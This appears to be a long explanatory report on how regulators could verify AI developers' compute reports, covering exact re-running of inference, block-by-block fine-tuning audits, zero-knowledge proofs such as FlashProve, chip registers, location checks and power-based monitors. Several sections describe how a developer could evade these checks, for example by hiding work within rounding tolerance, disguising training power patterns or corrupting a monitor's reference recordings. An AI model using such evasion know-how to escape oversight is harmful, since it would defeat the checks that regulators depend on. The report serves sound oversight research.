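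### Why the same calculation can give two results

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0. The type of chip can also change the result. In another example from the paper, the same short multiplication gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S chip and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

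An AI chip does thousands of additions in parallel, and the software determines how they are grouped. The grouping is usually fixed for a given setup, so repeating the work on that setup gives the same result. But in some programs, each parallel part adds to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions changes unpredictably between runs.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how often repeating inference gives identical results. Standard software on Nvidia chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, on every repeat under the same conditions, even across different A100 cards at different cloud companies. The exceptions came from certain programs for models with compressed integer weights. For example, one compressed version of Qwen 3 8B was repeatable with one such program but not with another.

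To repeat an answer exactly, the regulator's computer needs five pieces of information:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format in use
- how the developer split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra whole number per step. Software versions also matter, as the values inside one model differed by 1 to 5 per cent between two versions of Nvidia's software.

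*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted them by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. With one 8-bit method, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the batch, so the developer would have to record the whole batch. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected the results.

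Rounding can even help the regulator detect undeclared requests. Adding one to a batch changes the batch size, which may slightly change the declared answers. This doesn't always work. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, although it could still affect how the model generated the answer. Some newer software gives the same results for every batch size, which makes answers easier to repeat but removes this sign of extra requests.

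### Repeating the work on ordinary processors

If the regulator had to use the developer's type of chip, it would also have to obtain chips it might not trust. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Most of the tests covered single parts of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and in one of them all 71 million intermediate values matched. Cankaya also checked a full pass through the model. Badash and colleagues reproduced matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, on an ordinary processor for three generations of Nvidia chips. All 100,000 of their random tests matched exactly, but the team left whole models for later work.

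Cankaya estimates the cost of a daily check on 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One chip like those in the invented report could do this in under three hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Cankaya calculates that doing it in a day would take about three large server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the rounding.

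The second figure looks optimistic for current software. The program by Badash and colleagues took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, re-running one average request would take about five days, and re-running 3,200 a day would need about 16,000 processors. Server processors are faster and neither program is optimised, so these times could fall a lot, but for now re-running on AI chips is far more practical.

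The sample is also less likely to catch false requests than its size suggests, because its 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64. If 0.1 per cent of requests were false and scattered at random, the check would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one. But if the developer falsified whole batches at the same rate, the sample would provide only 50 independent draws, and the chance of detection would fall to 5 per cent. The regulator could avoid this by drawing each request from a different batch, but if the developer's software is sensitive to batch size, checking each request may require re-running most of its batch.

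### What a tolerance costs

The alternative to repeating the work exactly is to accept small differences in the results. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a separate tolerance for each model and type of operation, on the grounds that neural networks work well despite small rounding differences, which users rarely notice. Accepting these differences lets developers run their models at normal speed and lets the checks run on different makes of chip.

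A dishonest developer can also exploit the tolerance. It could hide data in the last digits of its results, or make small changes on purpose. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the paper on auditing fine-tuning, tested the second possibility by searching for the smallest changes to a model's internal values that would alter its output. With 16-bit numbers, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding differences, so any tolerance wide enough for honest work might let them through. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the deliberate changes stood out.

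The researchers therefore recommend using numbers of at least 32 bits when checking inference. Allowing a tolerance would then slow down developers that run their models in 16 bits or fewer. Exact repetition avoids this slowdown, as long as the developer records its setup accurately and avoids the few programs that give unpredictable results.

### Training is harder to repeat

Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training also works backwards through the network and combines updates from many chips, and some common programs for these steps add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable versions exist, and according to Cankaya, developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable. That is encouraging, but it does not show that an outsider could exactly repeat a segment of a large training run.

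Small differences also matter more in training because they build up, as each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Shavit expected even two runs on the same data to drift apart gradually, so the proposal lets the neutral cluster accept differences up to a limit that depends on the number of steps. Shorter segments keep the drift small but require the developer to save its weights more often.

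### Checking fine-tuning block by block

*Trusting What You Cannot See* reports the most detailed measurements of such checks on training. In its scenario, a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model and wants proof that the company did the work. The researchers divide the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. During training, the company saves and hashes the values at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment re-runs them without showing the customer the weights. Neighbouring blocks share their edge values, so the checks link into a chain.

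A block needs far less memory than the whole model. The environment in the tests had only 16 gigabytes, too little for either of the two language models. For 2,048 training examples, the results were:

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
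| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

For two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large, the extra time ranged from 25 to 83 per cent. Hashing usually took up most of it. The figures in the table are for a simple training method that stores little besides the weights. With AdamW, a popular method that keeps two more numbers for every weight, the extra time for Llama with medium-sized blocks rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

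Checking is slow because it runs on ordinary processors. Training Llama with medium-sized blocks took 76 seconds, and re-running one of its more than 100 blocks took 48 seconds. Many environments can work in parallel, but a regulator could still repeat only a small part of a large run.

How well this works depends on the kind of cheating. The researchers calculated these chances of detection for Llama, with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps:

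| Cheating | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a quarter of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that read the data | 97.8% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Skipped steps affect many blocks, so a small sample is enough to find them. Bad data enters only through the first layers, so a customer who suspects it can concentrate on those. A single change to a few layers is the hardest to find because the customer has to pick an affected block by chance, but the change is obvious once they do. The researchers tried two known methods of planting hidden behaviour in a model, and both caused differences far larger than rounding error in the affected blocks.

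They also argue that false alarms are impossible for most kinds of cheating and unlikely for altered weights. This is plausible given the size of the differences, but an audit with thousands of checks would need the false-alarm rate over many honest runs, which they did not measure.

Storage would be a problem for longer training. At 146 gigabytes for 2,048 examples, two million examples would take over 140 terabytes, and Llama-3.1-8B is a small model. A developer could save less and recalculate the missing values when the regulator asks for them, but only if its training is exactly repeatable.

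A regulator would also start with less information than the customer. The customer supplies the training data and agrees to the settings, and the cloud company has already published a hash of the starting model. Every check depends on these three things. A regulator auditing a developer's own model has only the developer's word for the data, so the developer could use the kind of fake transcript that Shavit could not rule out.

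## Checking claims with zero-knowledge proofs

A regulator that re-runs work needs a computer that both sides trust with the weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The developer runs the calculation on its own chips and produces a file that lets the regulator check the declared result without seeing the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such proofs as methods for one party to show another that a statement is true while revealing nothing more. The drawback is that making the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

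### A proof about a two-weight model

Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies each by an input and adds the results, so for the inputs 2 and 4 it gives:

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

The developer wants to prove that its model gives 26 for these inputs. Both sides use arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 100, so 101 becomes 0 and 120 becomes 19.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the two weights.
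2. It writes the calculation as an equation, 2a + 4b = 26, where a and b are the committed weights.
3. It picks a random number to mask each weight, here 40 and 70, and publishes a commitment to these masks. It also publishes the model's result for the masks: 40 × 2 + 70 × 4 = 360, which becomes 57.
4. The regulator picks a random number from 0 to 100, here 10.
5. The developer multiplies each weight by 10 and adds its mask. This gives 40 + 30 = 70 and 70 + 50 = 120, which becomes 19. It sends 70 and 19.
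6. The regulator puts these through the model: 70 × 2 + 19 × 4 = 216, which becomes 14. The masks' result plus ten times the claimed output should be the same, and it is: 57 + 10 × 26 = 317, which also becomes 14.

The regulator must also check that 70 and 19 come from the committed weights and masks. To do this in the example, it needs commitments that it can add together without opening them, which ordinary hashes do not allow.

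A proof system is sound if a false statement has almost no chance of passing. If the developer had claimed an output of 30, the claim could have passed the check with only one of the regulator's 101 possible numbers, whatever the developer published in step 3. Real systems choose from so many numbers that the chance of a false claim passing is negligible.

The proof is zero-knowledge because the regulator learns nothing new about the weights from 70 and 19. Any other pair of weights that gives 26 could have produced the same two numbers with different masks.

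The developer can also produce the proof without the regulator by calculating the number in step 4 as a hash of everything it has published so far. If the range of possible numbers is large enough, the developer can't force the hash to be a convenient value. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check later.

A real model needs billions of such equations. Some steps in a neural network are neither additions nor multiplications. For these, the developer can prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The system then combines the equations so the regulator can check them all with relatively little work.

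### Anthropic's FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic built it with researchers at institutions including the Swiss university EPFL, and says such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these results:

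| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |

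The regulator doesn't need a GPU to check a proof. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number of tokens, more than 5,000 times faster, although the two tests may have used different hardware.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three choices. The work grows with the 17 billion weights used for each token rather than all 400 billion. The system generates proofs after the model has finished answering, so it can process the tokens of many requests together. It also loads the weights onto the chip a piece at a time, so a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. Batching raised the chip's proving speed from 17 tokens per second with one request to 111 with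 24.

The most serious restriction is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, about two pages of text. The average request in Cankaya's cost estimate for re-running was 6,000 tokens, nearly six times that limit. A developer could hide a forbidden use by putting it in requests over the limit.

Anthropic tested a version of Maverick compressed to 4 bits per weight, but measured ordinary inference with an 8-bit version. The overhead therefore compares two different calculations, and a proof about one version doesn't cover answers from the other.

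The startup Attestable reported a longer limit of 16,000 tokens in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable's system converts the model's main multiplications to whole-number arithmetic. The rounding this involves can change the model's answers slightly, so a developer would have to serve customers with the converted model for the proofs to match. Attestable labels its speed measurements as early results from a single H100.

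A regulator would also have to trust the proof software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and it gave the same result as the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

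The software that makes the proofs has no such mathematical guarantee. A mistake in it can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it could expose the weights. Suppose the developer in the small example reused the masks 40 and 70, and the regulator picked 11 the second time. The answers would be 73 and 24. The regulator could then subtract the first answers, 70 and 19, to get the secret weights, 3 and 5. The developer therefore has as much reason to audit this software as the regulator has to audit the checker.

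Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, after researchers spent two years narrowing a gap of many orders of magnitude. An overhead of 70 to 95 times is still far too high for a company to prove every answer it gives.

### The cost of proving a sample

If the developer proves only some requests, the extra GPU time is:

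share of traffic proved × 70 to 95

| Share of traffic proved | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7,000–9,500% |
| 1% | 70–95% |
| 0.1% | 7–9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.7–0.95% |

Proving 1 per cent of traffic would nearly double a developer's inference costs, but proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent. As with re-running, the developer must commit to its answers before the regulator picks the sample.

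The regulator needs as many proofs as it would need re-runs, so 3,000 if one answer in 1,000 came from an undeclared model. The developer would be unable to prove such an answer. For a model like Maverick and requests of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take:

3,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 28,000 seconds

That is just under eight hours on one H100. The regulator would receive about 56 gigabytes of proofs. Extra threads barely speed up a single check, so the regulator should run many checks in parallel. If it ran 24 at a time and they didn't slow each other down, all 3,000 would take about 45 minutes.

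Re-running the same requests would take about 1/70 to 1/95 of the GPU time needed to prove them. A regulator with a trusted computer to re-run them on therefore has little reason to ask for proofs. Proofs make more sense between states that can't agree on a computer to trust, or for a developer that refuses to load its weights onto anyone else's machine.

### A proposal for proving training runs

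Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover how every weight changes. Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently handle long series of training steps on models with billions of weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites a later estimate that proofs would multiply the computing needed by about 500,000. At that rate, the chips in the invented report would need about 41,000 years to prove their 30-day run.

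The paper, from June 2026, argues that these judgements apply to the methods of the time and that a different design could avoid the problem. Existing systems prove every operation, and they use exact arithmetic like that in the small example, whereas AI chips round their results. The new design would prove only random samples and would reproduce the chips' rounding. It covers pre-training of dense models and has five steps:

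1. Before training, the developer writes a specification of every operation in a training step, including the number formats and the order of the data. It publishes one hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step. Each step's hashes go into a chain.
3. Devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
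4. An auditor signs the chain so that the developer can no longer change it, then picks a training step and some random entries in its tables.
5. The developer reloads the weights saved at that step and repeats the work on its own chips. It then proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the specification.

The scheme closely resembles Shavit's but uses a proof instead of the neutral cluster. It produces three types of proof, including "genesis proofs" and "step proofs". For the genesis proof, which comes first, the auditor picks random training examples, and the developer proves that one complete training step on them followed the specification. Step proofs cover the samples that the auditor picks during or after the run.

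The third type, an "ex-ante attestation", enforces a promise the developer made before training, such as a limit on total FLOP. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit. This would give the regulator proof of the central figure in a compute report. As in Shavit's scheme, the regulator would also want proof that the starting weights were random.

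The sampling is good at detecting widespread errors. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a fault that affects at least 1 per cent of a table is about 10⁻²⁰. But if a developer altered only 0.01 per cent of the entries, a sample of that size would include an altered entry just 37 per cent of the time. To detect the change, the auditor would also have to pick the right table at the right step.

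Nobody has built the whole system. The cost figures come partly from tests and partly from estimates:

| Part of the system | Extra training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making repeated work give identical results | 1.6–8.2% | Test of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s |
| Hashing the intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
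| Total for a model with 405 billion weights | About 2–10% | Estimate |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that making and checking the proofs would cost a fraction of 1 per cent of the training budget. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new checking chips.

The cost and the date both depend on unsolved problems, and the paper lists 13 of them. One is that requiring repeatable results slows the backward pass of the operation that relates tokens to each other by 23 to 82 per cent, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Another is that making one common method of splitting a model across chips repeatable reduces the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64 to 89 per cent. The total in the table assumes that developers avoid this method or that someone writes better software for it.

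The riskiest gap is the zero-knowledge proof for the backward pass of training. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated one for a model with even a million weights, and failure to do so would force a redesign. The paper also describes an earlier system that proved single fine-tuning steps on models with 13 billion weights, so the gap presumably concerns full training in the chips' own arithmetic, which that system did not attempt.

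The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. Many of the largest models depend on at least one of these.

The old judgement therefore still holds for training, and a regulator could not ask for such a proof today. The new proposal would make proofs practical by using far fewer of them and relying on hashes and network devices for the rest, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a whole run with little computation. FlashProve has weakened the case against proofs of inference much more, since it works on a model of realistic size.

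### What a proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved, so the developer has to choose that statement carefully. In the small example, the regulator learns that 2a + 4b = 26. If the developer then proves that the inputs 1 and 1 give 8, the regulator also learns that a + b = 8 and can work out both weights, even though neither proof revealed anything beyond its statement. Solving for 400 billion weights would not be this easy, but the developer still has to consider what its statements reveal in combination.

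FlashProve's basic statement links a committed model to a request and an answer. A customer already has both, but a regulator checking random traffic would have to read customers' private conversations. In principle, the developer could also commit to the texts and prove something narrower, such as that an approved model produced the hidden answer, but this would require a different statement and probably a larger proof.

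The statement also has to cover how the model picks each token, which language models usually do partly at random. If the developer can choose the random numbers, it can try many and keep the answer it likes, and the proof will still pass.

In the training proposal, the specification stays secret, but outsiders could infer the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model. The running total of FLOP is public too, and this may reveal more than it seems to. Suppose the total rises by 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at each step and a competitor guesses that a step covers 16 million tokens. The formula for dense models then gives the number of weights:

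(3.9 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (6 × 1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹

The developer could keep the running total hidden and prove only that it stayed below the limit, which is all that a threshold requires.

A proof of inference also does not show which chip did the original work, or when. According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic sees for regulators is confirming that hardware is serving inference, but a developer could make the proofs later on another machine. It could produce the 3,000 proofs on one H100 in a working day while thousands of other chips trained a model it never declared. The network devices in the training proposal would record that training run only if it used the cables they monitored.

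## Finding computing that was left out of the report

The developer in the invented report could pass every check described so far and still train a second model in secret. Suppose it owns 10,100 chips, uses 10,000 for the declared run and trains the second model on the other 100. The model hash, GPU-hours, FLOP total and signature in its report are all correct. Re-running a sample or demanding a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't reveal the second run, because both methods start from records that the developer hands over, and it hands over none for the extra chips.

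The second model could also run on the declared chips, which reach only 40 per cent of their peak speed in the hypothetical run. If another job used some of the remaining capacity, every line of the report could still be true, because the report describes only one model.

### What 1 per cent adds up to

A hundred chips fit into 13 servers of eight. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they do 10¹⁷, and the time they need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, is:

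10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The same chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach the European threshold, so a European regulator could probably tolerate a gap this small.

The 10,000 declared chips could do about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at full speed. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of that.

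*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The regulator has to make sure that no chips are hidden from it and that the chips it knows about run no undeclared work. A developer that wants to cheat will use either hidden chips or known ones, whichever is less likely to expose it. If the checks on known chips would catch 99 per cent of violations but the search for hidden chips would catch only 20 per cent, the regulator's chance of catching that developer is 20 per cent. The developer could also split the work between hidden and known chips and keep each part small.

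### Chips the regulator does not know of

Investigators can start with sales records, but these list the buyer, who may not be the user. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. A developer that only wants to deceive its own government doesn't have to smuggle chips, because it could buy them through a subsidiary that it leaves out of its reports.

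A chip register would track each chip from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Several smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might also train a large model together. The chip supply chain is narrow and so easier to watch. If the register listed 10,100 chips for the developer in the example, the regulator would see that 100 were missing from the report. The developer might claim that the missing chips had broken, so the rules should require it to hand in broken chips.

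The register is useful only if someone checks that the chips are in the locations it lists. Inspectors could start counting them now and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers video inspections as a cheaper option but warns that a company could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. As Transformer's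 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, this doesn't reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

The method depends on the secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by answering from a different machine. IAPS adds that the checks provide little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using the checks to look for anomalies, then sending inspectors or asking for a video inspection.

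### CSET's assessment of location checks

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether its results can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily regulators can repeat it. They favour a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The messages cost less than inspections and become more attractive as the number of chips grows.

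CSET concludes that the United States could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The two costs are hard to compare because CSET's proposal also includes inspections. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention.

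CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to require a particular one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

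A central record like this would be more useful for checking compute reports than the location measurements themselves. Export officials mainly need to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, while a regulator checking compute reports needs to know whose report should include the chip, and a hidden chip may be in the building next door. If a chip in the record stays offline and doesn't respond to messages, inspectors have a reason to look for it. A chip that responds to every message from the right place could still be running undeclared work.

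### What an electricity meter can miss

For known chips, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The developer keeps a record of what its chips did, the regulator verifies as much of it as possible, and the developer shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The regulator also needs evidence that the chips did no undeclared work in the gaps. This evidence could come from the network devices in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* or from the electricity supply, since every operation uses energy.

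Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing could go undetected even with a perfect electricity meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and the data. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 16-bit numbers, so a job of 10¹⁸ operations could use anything from 1.1 to 2.2 megajoules. If the declared job is at the low end, the developer can use another 1.1 megajoules for hidden work and the total will still be plausible for the declared job alone. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure the researchers allowed for hidden work, that is enough energy for about 2 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, twice as many as the developer declared.

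The hidden work must also fit into the time that the chips have free. With both limits, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116 per cent of the chips' full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast. The upper figure assumes that everything favours the developer at once, which may not be possible in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent.

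When the regulator could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the researchers imposed their other restrictions on the developer, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. That is a big improvement, but still almost six times the gap in the example. At that limit, a developer with 10,000 chips could leave 10²⁴ FLOP out of its report in about 20 days.

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. During large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause about once a second to exchange results. The same researchers developed a method to follow this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

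They also tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The most effective one left 13 per cent of runs undetected after a day. In a small experiment on a real chip, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well. It is unclear whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

These simulations don't cover a hidden run on 1 per cent of the chips. The main training run used 90 per cent of the AI work's peak power, and smaller training runs used another 5 per cent whether or not there was a large run to find. The method was therefore designed to find a data centre's main activity against a background of small jobs, and a hidden run on 100 chips would look like part of that background.

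### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

A sensor close to the chip can pick up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 models during training and inference. They used the recordings to build a classifier that labels new recordings as training, inference or other work. It was 97 per cent accurate on unfamiliar types of model. One method of disguising the work reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a second test raised it again.

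A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and a developer may think of a disguise that they don't include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried learning only what the declared work looks like and treating everything else as suspicious. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The AI work all came from a language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The method has four steps:

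1. The regulator records the chip's current during each kind of declared work. Here these were reading prompts, generating text and idling.
2. A program learns the typical features of these recordings and gives every new five-second stretch a score for how unusual it is.
3. The regulator sets an alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 5 per cent of those stretches would exceed it.
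4. During monitoring, the program scores a new, overlapping stretch every second. The alarm starts when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

For the main test, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within ordinary inference on a day that the program had not learned from.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden bursts detected | 188 of 188 |
| Median delay before the alarm | 3.0 seconds |
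| False alarms | 1 in 8.8 hours of declared work |

In separate recordings, the program also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training stretches under each of five types of disguise. A determined developer might adapt a disguise to the detector, but none of the five was adapted in this way.

The false-alarm figure is less certain than it looks because the chip was generating text for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but the true rate during text generation could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm in 8.8 hours would be too many for a large cluster. If each of 10,000 chips had its own probe and the same rate, inspectors would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

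An alarm also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI set off the alarm almost constantly. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. A developer that runs several kinds of work has to declare all of them, and the regulator has to record each one. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so the regulator would at least notice this mistake.

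A corrupt reference is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without any sign of a problem. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of declared work that set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold, and the monitor then missed every stretch of the hidden run that was hardest to distinguish from declared work, without raising any extra alarms.

Testing the monitor on training that the regulator ran openly would not have exposed the problem. Even with the corrupt threshold, the monitor flagged more than 99 per cent of open training, which looks less like the declared work than the hidden run did. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

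The regulator should also supervise the recording, and spread it over several days, because in one check a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days. Supervision brings back the original problem of knowing what the chip is running, but only for a few sessions, when inspectors can be present.

Using a classifier instead doesn't avoid these difficulties. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and tested them on the new recordings. One labelled all the prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden runs completely.

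### Timed tasks and memory tests

The regulator can also give the chip a task and time it, since a chip that is secretly doing other work should take longer to finish. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four such tasks, which are meant to work even if the regulator trusts neither the chip nor the server around it.

| Task | What the chip has to do | Chip used in the tests |
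|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a set value | Nvidia T4 |
| Chain of squarings | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step depending on the last | Nvidia T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply tables of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers until a result has a suitable hash | Nvidia H100 |
| Memory test | Hash random data that is already in the chip's memory | Nvidia H100 |

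Each task contains new random numbers so that the developer cannot prepare answers in advance. The regulator checks that the answer is correct and arrives on time.

Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The squarings slow down when other work needs the chip's general-purpose cores, while the matrix puzzle competes for the tensor cores.

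The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data, which software can't compress. If the developer moves that data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower connection. In 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, took up so much memory that it pushed some of the data out, and the delay made the model detectable.

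The other three tasks ran continuously, which increased power use, occupied memory and slowed the language models running alongside them. The memory test ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and had almost no effect on power use or speed. However, the random data took up the 60 gigabytes the whole time, which would leave little of a standard H100's 80 gigabytes for declared work.

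This makes the memory test most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, such as those listed as idle in a compute allocation disclosure. A chip nearly full of random data has no room for a large model, although a small one might fit in the remaining memory without causing a delay. On busy chips, the regulator would have to interrupt the declared work or accept a much smaller test.

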